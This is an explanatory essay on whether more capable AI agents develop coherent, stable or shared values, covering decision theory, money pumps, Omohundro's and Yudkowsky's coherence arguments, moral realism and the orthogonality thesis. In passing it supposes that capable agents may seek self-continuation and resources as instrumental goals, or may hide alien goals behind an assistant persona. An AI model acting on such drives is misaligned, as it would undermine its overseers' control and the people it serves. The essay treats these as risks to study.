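# Whether increasing capability drives AI agents toward convergent values

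## What consistent, stable and shared values mean

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals with little human oversight, typically by having a language model make plans, use tools such as a web browser, and act on the results. Developers keep making these agents more capable, and researchers disagree about how that affects the agents' values, meaning roughly what they favour when they have a choice. Different agents might come to value the same things, each might develop an orderly set of values that has little in common with any other agent's, or greater capability might not make their values more orderly or more alike. The answer matters for safety because, as *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues, the danger a system poses depends on what it is inclined to do as well as on what it can do.

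Part of the disagreement arises because writers use "coherent", "stable" and "convergent" almost interchangeably to describe an agent's values, and then offer evidence for one as if it supported another. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices ought to fit together, provides the vocabulary for distinguishing them.

### Preferences and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation in which an agent ranks one thing above another. Mary can prefer tea to coffee even if tea is no better and she does not much like it. Some economists equate her preference with her disposition to pick tea. According to the encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take her preference to be a judgment that explains why she picks tea.

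An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. A shopper has complete preferences over two identical apples and a pear if she prefers either apple to the pear and doesn't care which apple she gets. But someone may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, without finding the two losses exactly equal. Her preferences are then incomplete. If preferring an option just means choosing it, however, anyone who is forced to choose has a preference. The same is true of the language models that Mazeika and colleagues study, which are instructed to reply only "A" or "B". They therefore assess completeness indirectly, by measuring how decisively a model picks the same option when they reword or reorder the comparison.

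Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Reasonable people can easily have preferences that form a cycle instead. Suppose a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments two at a time, and each box holds a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier, box 2 to box 3 because its green ball is prettier, and box 3 to box 1 because its blue ball is prettier, with everything else tied in each comparison.

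If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them by assigning each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. For the traveller above, it could assign 3 to Cardiff, 2 to Bangkok and 1 to Amsterdam, or equally 100, 2 and 1, because only the order of the numbers matters at this stage.

Finding out how much more the traveller likes Cardiff takes a lottery, an option that yields each of several prizes with a known probability. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok must sit at 3/4, because that is the lottery's expected utility: the average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In the general form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's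 *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a lottery L with prizes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ has expected utility

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

which for the traveller is (1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Had she put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the conditions under which an agent's preferences over lotteries always fit this formula.

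Because the scale is arbitrary, utilities don't show which of two agents cares more about an outcome. Two travellers can share every preference, including preferences between lotteries, even if one loves Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad option. Researchers who compare models therefore look for similar patterns, checking whether the outcomes near the top of one model's scale are also near the top of another's.

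### Three properties that come apart

Coherence, or consistency, means that one agent's preferences fit together at a given time. Stability means that one agent keeps the same values over time. Convergence means that different agents come to hold similar values, so a single model's values becoming stable does not count as convergence.

Two people can have perfectly coherent preferences and still disagree completely. If the traveller ranks Cardiff over Bangkok over Amsterdam (C > B > A) and her companion ranks them in the opposite order (A > B > C), they disagree about every pair of cities, yet both sets of preferences are complete and transitive, and both have a utility function. Neither ranking violates the theory, which *Decision Theory* describes as "a minimal account of rationality" that leaves aside which desires are appropriate.

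Two agents can also have the same average preferences without either being very coherent. Suppose each chooses Cardiff over Bangkok 60% of the time, Bangkok over Amsterdam 60% of the time and Cardiff over Amsterdam 60% of the time, with every answer independent of the others. When one agent answers each of the three questions once, its answers form a cycle 24% of the time, compared with 25% for coin tosses. The two agents give the same answer to any single question only 52% of the time. A researcher who saw only the averages would report perfect agreement, even though neither agent has much of a consistent ranking.

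Suppose a single agent ranks Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam throughout January, Bangkok above Amsterdam above Cardiff throughout February, and Amsterdam above Cardiff above Bangkok throughout March. Its preferences are consistent on any given day. But if the three months' answers are pooled, Cardiff beats Bangkok two times in three, Bangkok beats Amsterdam two times in three, and Amsterdam beats Cardiff two times in three. The agent never had these cyclic preferences, and an experimenter could easily mistake its change of values for incoherence. Pooling three different agents with those rankings produces the same cycle, which is known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox. A change in values counts as drift if the agent did not choose it or would not earlier have endorsed it. Someone who likes Cardiff less after reading a good guidebook has changed her mind, which is not drift.

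Preferences can also be stable without being coherent. The ornament buyer, for example, may keep the same circular preferences for twenty years. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues gave twenty language models pairs of tasks to choose between. Several strongly favoured an option because of its position on the page, regardless of its content. Such a bias can be stable and still produce circular preferences.

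The last distinction is between terminal values, which are things an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental values, which are things it wants as a means to something else. Two agents can share instrumental values while their terminal values conflict. For example, a hospital charity and a casino developer may both want the same plot of land. Finding that capable agents all want money or computing power would therefore not show that they want it for the same purpose. Mazeika and colleagues test for the difference between the two kinds of value with short scenarios in which one starting position leads to a good outcome with, say, 70% probability and another with 20%. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, an agent that wants the starting positions purely as means should value them at 0.7 and 0.2.

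### What a language model is, and what "more capable" means

A language model is a neural network, a large web of connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are called parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers have the network predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no specific purpose. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on selected examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. They use reinforcement learning to favour answers that people like or that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Many recent models also learn to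 reason by writing out intermediate steps before they answer.

Capability is how well a system performs across tasks, and no single number fully measures it. Studies of values use three stand-ins. The first is parameter count, the size of the network. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) compare models of different sizes from one family, Qwen3, and call size an "imperfect proxy for intelligence". The second is a benchmark score. Mazeika and colleagues rank their models by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but leading models now score above 90% on it, so it no longer separates them. Wang and colleagues switched for that reason to a composite index, on which their models score from 12 to 57. The third is how long a model spends reasoning, which can vary while its size stays fixed.

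These measures often disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less to size alone. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs, to give the small model much of a large one's skill. A model may also do very well on a hard examination and fail at some basic task, so its rank depends on which tasks are scored.

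The apparent link between capability and coherent values can depend on whether capability is measured by model size or by the use of reasoning. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same rival statement. A coherent chooser should never pick a statement less often as it becomes more attractive. With reasoning switched off, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models from OpenAI passed this test in 25.3% of cases, the middle one in 54.1% and the largest in 41.3%. With reasoning on, the figures rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Coherence therefore improved with reasoning in all three models but had no steady relation to their size.

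### Whether a model's choices express values

All of this assumes that a model's "A" or "B" expresses something like a preference, and philosophers dispute that. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If this is correct, a model that types "I prefer A" has not reported a preference, though it may still have a regular tendency to pick A. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) is more sympathetic to the idea that models have preferences. To assess whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions, it examines their internal representations and their dispositions to act separately, and it argues that models meet key conditions from each of the main philosophical theories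 of representation.

It is also unclear whose values these would be. During pretraining, a network learns to continue text by every sort of author, and so to simulate many characters. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), post-training then refines one of them, "the Assistant", whose personality and preferences account for most of what users see. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete this account is. At one extreme, the network might have alien goals of its own and only play the Assistant; at the other, it might have no goals and run the character much as an operating system runs a program. Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might select which character appears, and that selection may itself serve a goal. A test could therefore find that one character's preferences are fully consistent and still reveal little about the other characters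 the same network can produce.

One of their experiments shows how hard it is to draw the line. They gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide the model's next task. Heads meant a dice problem, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. Post-training had evidently given the model a preference that affected its output even when it was not writing the Assistant's lines.

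Experimenters mostly use a less demanding definition of values. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose, and take no position on whether models experience anything. They require each model to start on the task it picks, so that the choice has a consequence. Such dispositions also affect behavior outside questionnaires. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models worked at a task that led to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money.

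### Three views of what capability does

One view is that greater capability makes each agent's values more consistent but doesn't make different agents' values more alike. Circular and contradictory preferences get in the way of whatever an agent wants, so a more capable agent loses them. But what it wants still depends on how it came to be, so two such agents may both be perfectly coherent and have opposed values.

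Others think that agents' values will become more alike as the agents grow more capable, because of something the agents share, such as the data they learn from or the reasons they come to recognise.

The remaining view is that capability brings neither consistency nor convergence. More capable agents may still behave inconsistently, especially on long and difficult tasks, and they need not become more alike.

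## The view that capability makes an agent consistent

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Steve Omohundro predicted that any AI able to improve itself would come to behave like the rational agent of economics textbooks, whatever its initial design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, set out the reasoning at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Both argue that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility will sometimes throw away things it wants, and that a capable enough agent would stop wasting them.

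### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, whose prizes may themselves be lotteries. Write pL + (1 − p)N for the gamble that yields lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern place four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences:

1. Completeness, as defined earlier, across all lotteries.
2. Transitivity, also as defined earlier, but with "finds at least as good as" in place of "prefers".
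3. Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
4. Independence: the agent prefers L to M exactly when it prefers pL + (1 − p)N to pM + (1 − p)N, for any lottery N and any p above zero.

Continuity rules out treating an outcome as infinitely bad. Someone who would rather stay at home than take a free holiday, no matter how small the chance of a plane crash, violates continuity. Independence means that an agent's preference between two options does not change when the same third lottery is mixed into both in the same proportion.

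An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for every pair of lotteries,

the agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

Any other function that does the same job has the form u′ = au + b, where a is positive.

The proof builds the utility function from points of indifference. The traveller from before gives Cardiff, her favourite city, a utility of 1 and Amsterdam, her least favourite, a utility of 0. Continuity guarantees that for each city in between, there is some lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam that she likes exactly as much as that city. The city's utility is the chance of Cardiff in that lottery. For Bangkok, this is 3/4. If we add Dublin to her list and she likes it exactly as much as a lottery with a 1/2 chance of Cardiff, Dublin's utility is 1/2.

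She now chooses between a coin toss that sends her to Bangkok or Dublin and a lottery with a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam. Independence lets her replace any prize with one she values equally, so she can replace Bangkok and Dublin with their matching lotteries. The coin toss then gives her a (1/2 × 3/4) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/8 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. Since 62.5% is higher than 60%, she takes the coin toss. Every lottery over the four cities reduces in this way to a single chance of Cardiff, and that chance is its expected utility.

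Rescaling her utilities doesn't change which option scores higher. On the earlier scale from 1 to 5, the coin toss still wins, by 3.5 to 3.4. Squaring the original numbers keeps the cities in the same order but lowers Bangkok to 0.5625 and Dublin to 0.25. The coin toss would then score about 0.41 against 0.6 for the alternative, even though she prefers the coin toss. This is why the theorem allows only changes of unit and zero point.

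The theorem shows only that the traveller's choices fit the formula. She doesn't need to calculate any of this or have a number for Bangkok in her head.

### What inconsistency costs

It also gives her no reason to obey the axioms. Omohundro recognised that an AI that had developed in some complicated way might not satisfy any particular list of axioms, so he argued instead from what it would lose by violating them. He defined a "vulnerability" as something that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view.

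The simplest case is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and $10. It pays a dealer a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, which leaves it with A and $7. After nine trades it has A and $1, although it could have kept A and the full $10 by refusing to trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version that works even if only one of the three preferences is strict. The agent makes the other two swaps for free and pays only for the one it strictly prefers.

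An agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources even when no dealer exploits it. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who buys the transplant and turns down the machine could have saved two more lives for a tenth of the money. To avoid this waste, he has to spend roughly as if each life had the same price throughout the budget, even if he finds it offensive to put a price on a life. The exception is when an option costs more than the money left.

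The same holds for agents that want several things. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost three apples, whatever an orange is worth to her. She lost them because she valued an orange at four apples when buying and at two or three when selling.

Violations of independence are harder to spot. In a well-known experiment, the Allais paradox, most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $5 million has a utility of 1, the first preference requires $1 million to have a utility above 0.9. The second requires half that utility to be less than 0.45, which puts it below 0.9, so no utility function fits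 both preferences.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* shows how these preferences can lose money. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss beforehand gives the player a 50% chance of getting nothing. Suppose a switch, initially set to the $1 million, determines which prize is at stake. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the game continues, the player now faces a choice between a sure $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and pays a second penny to move the switch back. Compared with leaving the switch alone, the player loses one penny if the coin ends the game and two if it doesn't.

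Not every axiom has such an argument behind it. An agent that violates continuity will pay a fixed amount to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which looks strange but doesn't guarantee a loss. Philosophers dispute whether agents with incomplete preferences must lose anything.

Beliefs can also be incoherent, and the matching argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who is 51% confident that a statement is true and 51% confident that it is false. To that person, 51 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and also for one that pays $1 if it is false. Buying both costs $1.02 and returns only $1, whether the statement is true or false.

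A Dutch book can also catch less obvious errors. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, a 70% chance that rain would cancel the match, and only a 20% chance of both rain and a cancelled match. The last figure should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. With prices that Yudkowsky uses, a bookmaker can exploit the error as follows:

- The agent buys ten tickets on rain at 60 cents each, and each pays $1 if it rains.
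- It buys ten tickets at 70 cents that pay $1 if rain cancels the match, with a refund if it stays dry.
- It sells the bookmaker ten tickets at 20 cents that pay $1 if it rains and the match is off.

If it stays dry, the agent loses $4. If it rains, it loses $1 whether or not the match goes ahead.

### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities in a lottery as given. That suits a roulette wheel, but as Omohundro points out, most decisions are more like betting on a horse race, where nobody knows the true odds. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers such cases. It starts from an agent's preferences among acts with uncertain results, such as backing one horse or another. If those preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they yield both a utility function and a set of probabilities, and the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility with them.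 For example, if someone could win the same prize by backing either the grey horse or the black one, and prefers to back the grey, then on Savage's account they must think the grey is more likely to win.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem provides another argument for using probabilities. It applies to rules that tell an agent how to act on whatever it observes, where each act has a given numerical loss in each possible state of the world. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Under certain mathematical conditions, any undominated rule is equivalent to starting with some probabilities, updating them on the evidence and minimising the expected loss. Yudkowsky regards this theorem as the real argument for weighing outcomes by probabilities, and presents his own examples only as partial illustrations of it.

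### The argument applied to AI

Put together, Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If no utility function and set of probabilities fit an agent's choices, then in some situations it will give up resources and get nothing it values in return.
2. Resources help with almost any goal, so these losses are bad by the standards of the agent, its developers or both.
3. The more capable an agent becomes, the more of these losses it or its developers will find and remove, provided that removing them is cheap enough.
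4. Sufficiently capable agents will therefore act, at least approximately, as if they were maximising expected utility.

Money pump and Dutch book arguments support the first premise, but only for the axioms they cover. To support the second, Omohundro lists four resources that every activity uses, whether the agent is a chess program or a charity: space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work).

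The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, compares three processes that could remove irrational behavior. Competition among businesses and among species puts pressure only on weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI could examine its own structure and look for every weakness it might have. In his earlier talk, Omohundro illustrated the limits of evolution with a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Natural selection would probably have removed the habit if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers.

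By that comparison, the training of today's language models resembles evolution more than self-examination. Reinforcement learning acts on what a model does in training, so it should remove an inconsistency that often lowers reward there but may leave one that never comes up. A shopping agent trained on a fixed budget, for example, has many chances to learn not to buy and return the same ticket, but it may never have practiced choosing between a hospital and a museum. If Omohundro is right about self-improving systems, agents that cannot yet inspect and repair themselves should be consistent across fewer kinds of choices than agents that can.

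Yudkowsky's version of the argument doesn't require the agent to modify itself. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the technical explainer site Arbital, describes an agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. It pays $50 for each taxi ride and ends up back where it started, $150 poorer. The agent or its programmers might notice the waste, and a training process that rewards success would tend to weed it out. None of this requires knowledge of decision theory or an objection to irrationality as such, because the lost money is enough to prompt a correction.

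The article also limits its conclusion to how an agent will look to people, because perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent has. For example, someone might ask an agent how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, and then how likely it is that both the statement and a helpful lemma are true. The lemma may suggest a proof, so the agent may give the second answer a higher probability, although two claims together can never be more probable than one of them alone. Even a very advanced agent could make this mistake. But if a mistake is large and simple enough for humans to predict, the agent should be able to predict it too and remove it with little computation. On this account, people should not expect to predict any specific serious inconsistency in an advanced agent.

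Arbital lists several ways a capable agent could remain inconsistent. An inconsistency might do no damage and so not be worth removing. The process that makes an agent capable might overlook a particular kind of mistake. Developers might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms with enormous computing power, and then prevent it from modifying itself. There may even be an undiscovered theory of decision that is better than expected utility. The article therefore advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents turned out not to be coherent.

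### Coherence as a pressure

The last step of the argument infers what an agent will become from what would benefit it. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, objects that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to maximise expected utility. An agent could know that its inconsistency is harmful to it and still not correct it.

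Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim that survives this objection. She argues that the theorems reveal an incentive towards coherence, which can make coherent agents more likely without making them inevitable. This can happen because an agent reforms its own preferences, because the people or processes that produce agents favour coherent ones, or because coherent agents outcompete the rest.

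One of Grace's examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership provided. Each decision looked reasonable to the assistant because it weighed money and gym access differently each time. An observer could invent a utility function that makes the whole sequence optimal, such as one that rewards agreeing to offers. Grace replies that the assistant would still have a reason to change if it is actually trying to save money and get its user a good membership, because it is failing at both.

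Whether it does so depends on its circumstances. A companion page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), gives four conditions for an agent to reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may lie in a relation among many preferences that it cannot easily inspect.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
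- The prospect of loss moves it to become coherent. An agent could instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since it approved of every trade along the way.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

Greater capability plausibly helps with the first condition and perhaps the last. It helps less with the second, because an inconsistency that nobody exploits does the agent little harm, however capable it is. But capability could make inconsistency more harmful by putting the agent in charge of larger budgets and longer projects, where small inconsistencies add up.

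Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and still make inconsistent choices in the Allais experiment. This is some evidence against a very strong pressure, but it isn't conclusive, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took human evolution far longer, and because how hard it is for an agent to reform itself depends on the tools it has. AI Impacts allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. This makes the weaker version of the view easier to defend but harder to test. One inconsistent model would not refute it, but inconsistencies that hinder a model's goals would be strong evidence against it if they persisted as models improved, even when they were easy to fix.

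### What coherence leaves open

By "converge", Omohundro means that self-improving systems will come to share a way of making decisions. He thinks their goals could still differ, so one system could spend its resources on earning money and another on world peace. But he expects them to seek some of the same means, such as energy and computing power.

The mathematics also leaves an agent's goals open. If a utility function U represents one coherent agent, then −U represents another. Changing the sign of every outcome's utility changes the sign of every lottery's expected utility, so the second agent ranks all lotteries in reverse order. The reversed preferences still satisfy the four axioms. They remain complete and transitive, continuity holds because each point of indifference stays where it was, and independence holds because both of the comparisons it links are reversed.

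The traveller's companion has utilities of −1 for Cardiff, −3/4 for Bangkok, −1/2 for Dublin and 0 for Amsterdam. To the companion, the coin toss between Bangkok and Dublin is worth −0.625 and the lottery with a 60% chance of Cardiff is worth −0.6, so the companion takes the lottery while the traveller takes the coin toss. They have opposite preferences between any two options, unless both are indifferent, and no money pump will work on either of them. Since the scaling factor a must be positive, no permitted change of scale can turn the traveller's utilities into her companion's.

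Coherence nevertheless rules out most sets of preferences. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to prefer one member of each pair to the other. Only 3,628,800 of these contain no cycle. But these remaining rankings don't collectively favour any outcome, since each of the ten comes top in exactly a tenth of them and the reverse of every ranking is also included. If capable agents tend to prefer particular outcomes, the cause must lie elsewhere, such as in their training or what they learn about the world. The theorems also don't settle whether almost any goal can accompany great capability, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky and others defend.

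Grace's guess about how agents reform supports the same conclusion. An agent that is indifferent to swapping a red ball for between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure like twelve, and is unlikely to suddenly want to ride a dolphin. If reform usually leaves agents close to their original values, agents that start with different values will end with different values.

Becoming coherent can make two agents less alike. Suppose both prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. One removes the cycle by reversing its preference for C over A, so it ranks the options A, B, C. The other reverses its preference for A over B, so it ranks them B, C, A. Both are now immune to the money pump, but they agree about only one of the three pairs, when before they agreed about all three. Grace notes that which preference an agent gives up will depend on how it is built.

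## The view that capable agents come to want the same things

Two agents can both be consistent and still have different values, so anyone who expects capable agents to agree needs another reason. One possible reason is that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants. Agents that reason well enough might then all discover these moral truths and act on them, much as mathematicians who have never met can prove the same theorem. A weaker view is that capable agents will share only means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, and will use them for different ends.

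### The argument from moral realism

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone believes or wants. With two further premises, it yields an argument for convergence:

1. There are moral truths.
2. The better an agent reasons, the more of these truths it comes to know.
3. An agent that grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it.
4. Agents that reason well enough will therefore be moved by the same moral truths, and to that extent will share terminal values.

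If people can discover moral truths by reasoning, an agent that reasons better than people in every other subject should presumably discover more of them. Moral realists can point to slavery, which many societies defended for centuries and later rejected, partly because of arguments anyone could follow.

But agents can know the same truths and still want different things. A doctor and a poisoner can agree on every fact about arsenic. Likewise, two agents could agree that cruelty is wrong while only one of them minds being cruel. The argument therefore depends on the premise that moral knowledge motivates anyone who has it, a view philosophers call motivational internalism. Externalists reject this premise and think moral knowledge motivates only those who already care about doing right.

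In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith defended a form of internalism, which ties motivation to moral judgment. Suppose a voter becomes convinced that she has been supporting the wrong party. If she is a good person, she will now want to vote for the other one. Internalism explains why her motivation changes with her judgment. An externalist has to say that her new desire came from a general desire she already had to do whatever was right. Smith thinks this misdescribes good people, who care directly about things like fairness and their friends' welfare.

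However, some people seem to make moral judgments without being moved by them. Someone with severe depression may know that she ought to help a friend but feel no inclination to do it. Smith allows for this by claiming only that a person who judges an act to be right is either moved to do it or practically irrational. That makes internalism more plausible but weakens the argument for convergence, since a capable agent might be irrational in Smith's sense, knowing what is right but remaining unmoved.

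Even an agent that always feels some moral motivation may not act on it, just as many smokers who want to quit keep smoking. Shared moral knowledge also might not give agents the same aims. If parents morally ought to put their own children first, two parents who agree completely about morality may still compete for the last place at a school.

### Smith's convergence claim

Smith also argues that fully rational agents would come to want the same things. On his account, a person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of that person would want them to do it in their actual circumstances. Fully rational agents have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and they deliberate well. Deliberating well includes looking for general desires that justify more specific ones. A man who wants to help his neighbour, his cousin and his colleague when they are ill may come to want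 to help sick people in general, and then find that he has no grounds for ignoring strangers. This resembles reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their judgments about cases until they fit together.

Smith claims that all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, whatever they wanted at the start. He thinks people take this for granted whenever they argue about reasons. Two friends who disagree about whether to break a promise each assume there is an answer the other could come to see. Smith accepts that if fully rational agents would not converge, there are no such reasons and therefore no moral facts.

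This coherence is much more demanding than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which don't require an agent to justify one desire by another. It might therefore lead agents to converge on the same desires where the axioms do not. Smith's evidence is that moral argument tends to produce agreement. But the people who argue share a biology and much of their upbringing, so their agreement is weak evidence about agents that share neither.

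### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and "final goals" to mean terminal values. For example, a highly intelligent system could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

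The thesis is plausible because the same planning ability can serve opposite goals. A program that finds the vaccination plan with the fewest deaths would find the one with the most if a programmer reversed one sign in its objective. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal could exist, that people able to build a human-level AI could give it any goal, and that the same is true of any superintelligent agent people could build, directly or indirectly.

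Bostrom draws support from David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every moral truth and remain unmoved because it lacked the relevant desire. But this theory doesn't rule out convergence. Smith accepts Hume's theory, and Bostrom cites him as one of its defenders. Smith also thinks that reasoning can show an agent which desires to have. To block Smith's conclusion, a follower of Hume needs the stronger claim that reason never favours one ultimate desire over another.

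The orthogonality thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong about motivation. A moral belief might motivate an agent slightly but be outweighed by a stronger desire. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) notes that Bostrom answers critics partly by appealing to the possibility of stable, overwhelming final goals. An agent might also plan very well but lack some other faculty it needs to grasp moral truths fully.

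A realist may object that this defence succeeds only because it defines intelligence to exclude moral insight. Bostrom replies that skill at achieving goals is what matters for predicting a system's behaviour. A system that plans very well but lacks moral insight would still be powerful, whether or not philosophers call it fully rational.

### Ideally coherent eccentrics

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines a perfectly consistent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who aims to cause as much suffering as possible. If he values each victim equally, he prefers a 60% chance of two victims to the certainty of one, because the expected number is 1.2. He has no false beliefs, knows exactly how much his victims suffer, and would not fall for a money pump. Sharon Street, another philosopher, calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics. She holds that an agent's reasons depend on its values,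 so Caligula may have no reason to stop, although everyone else has good reason to stop him.

Some eccentrics are less coherent than they look. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. On Monday, he would pay a dollar to swap a mildly painful operation on Wednesday for an agonising one on Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he would pay far more to swap back. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, cites her observation that if the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in effect working against each other. Caligula avoids this conflict because he wants the same thing every day. Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit's man is irrational, since the man could be a superb planner either way.

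Realists such as Parfit reply that Caligula is mistaken however consistent he is, because an act's causing agony is a reason not to do it, and he fails to respond to that reason. With this reply, realists defend moral truth but give up much of the case for convergence, because they concede that a coherent and well-informed agent can go on ignoring the reasons it has.

Another reply is that Caligula doesn't fully understand suffering, and that nobody who understood what agony is like could want it for its own sake. But if fully understanding it requires the capacity to feel pain, an AI without that capacity might still accurately predict how people in pain will behave. AI could then become more capable without gaining moral understanding.

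Smith could object that Caligula's desires lack a justification, but Caligula can offer a general one, that suffering is good wherever it occurs, including in himself. Smith later argued that simply being an agent commits one to certain desires. An ideal agent must be good both at knowing the world and at getting what it wants, and these can conflict, for instance if it wants to believe something false. Smith concludes that it must want not to interfere with its own reasoning, and that it must extend the same concern to other agents. The second conclusion is harder to accept, because Caligula needs his own mind to work properly but can pursue his aim while damaging other people's.

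### What is possible and what is likely

Caligula shows at most that an agent like him could exist. The orthogonality thesis is also about which agents are possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal. The thesis also doesn't imply that training is equally likely to produce every goal.

Bostrom argued that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal by hand. But language models learn from human writing in pretraining, and they may come to share values because they are trained on much of the same text. Convergence of this kind would be compatible with the orthogonality thesis and wouldn't show that the models had discovered moral truths.

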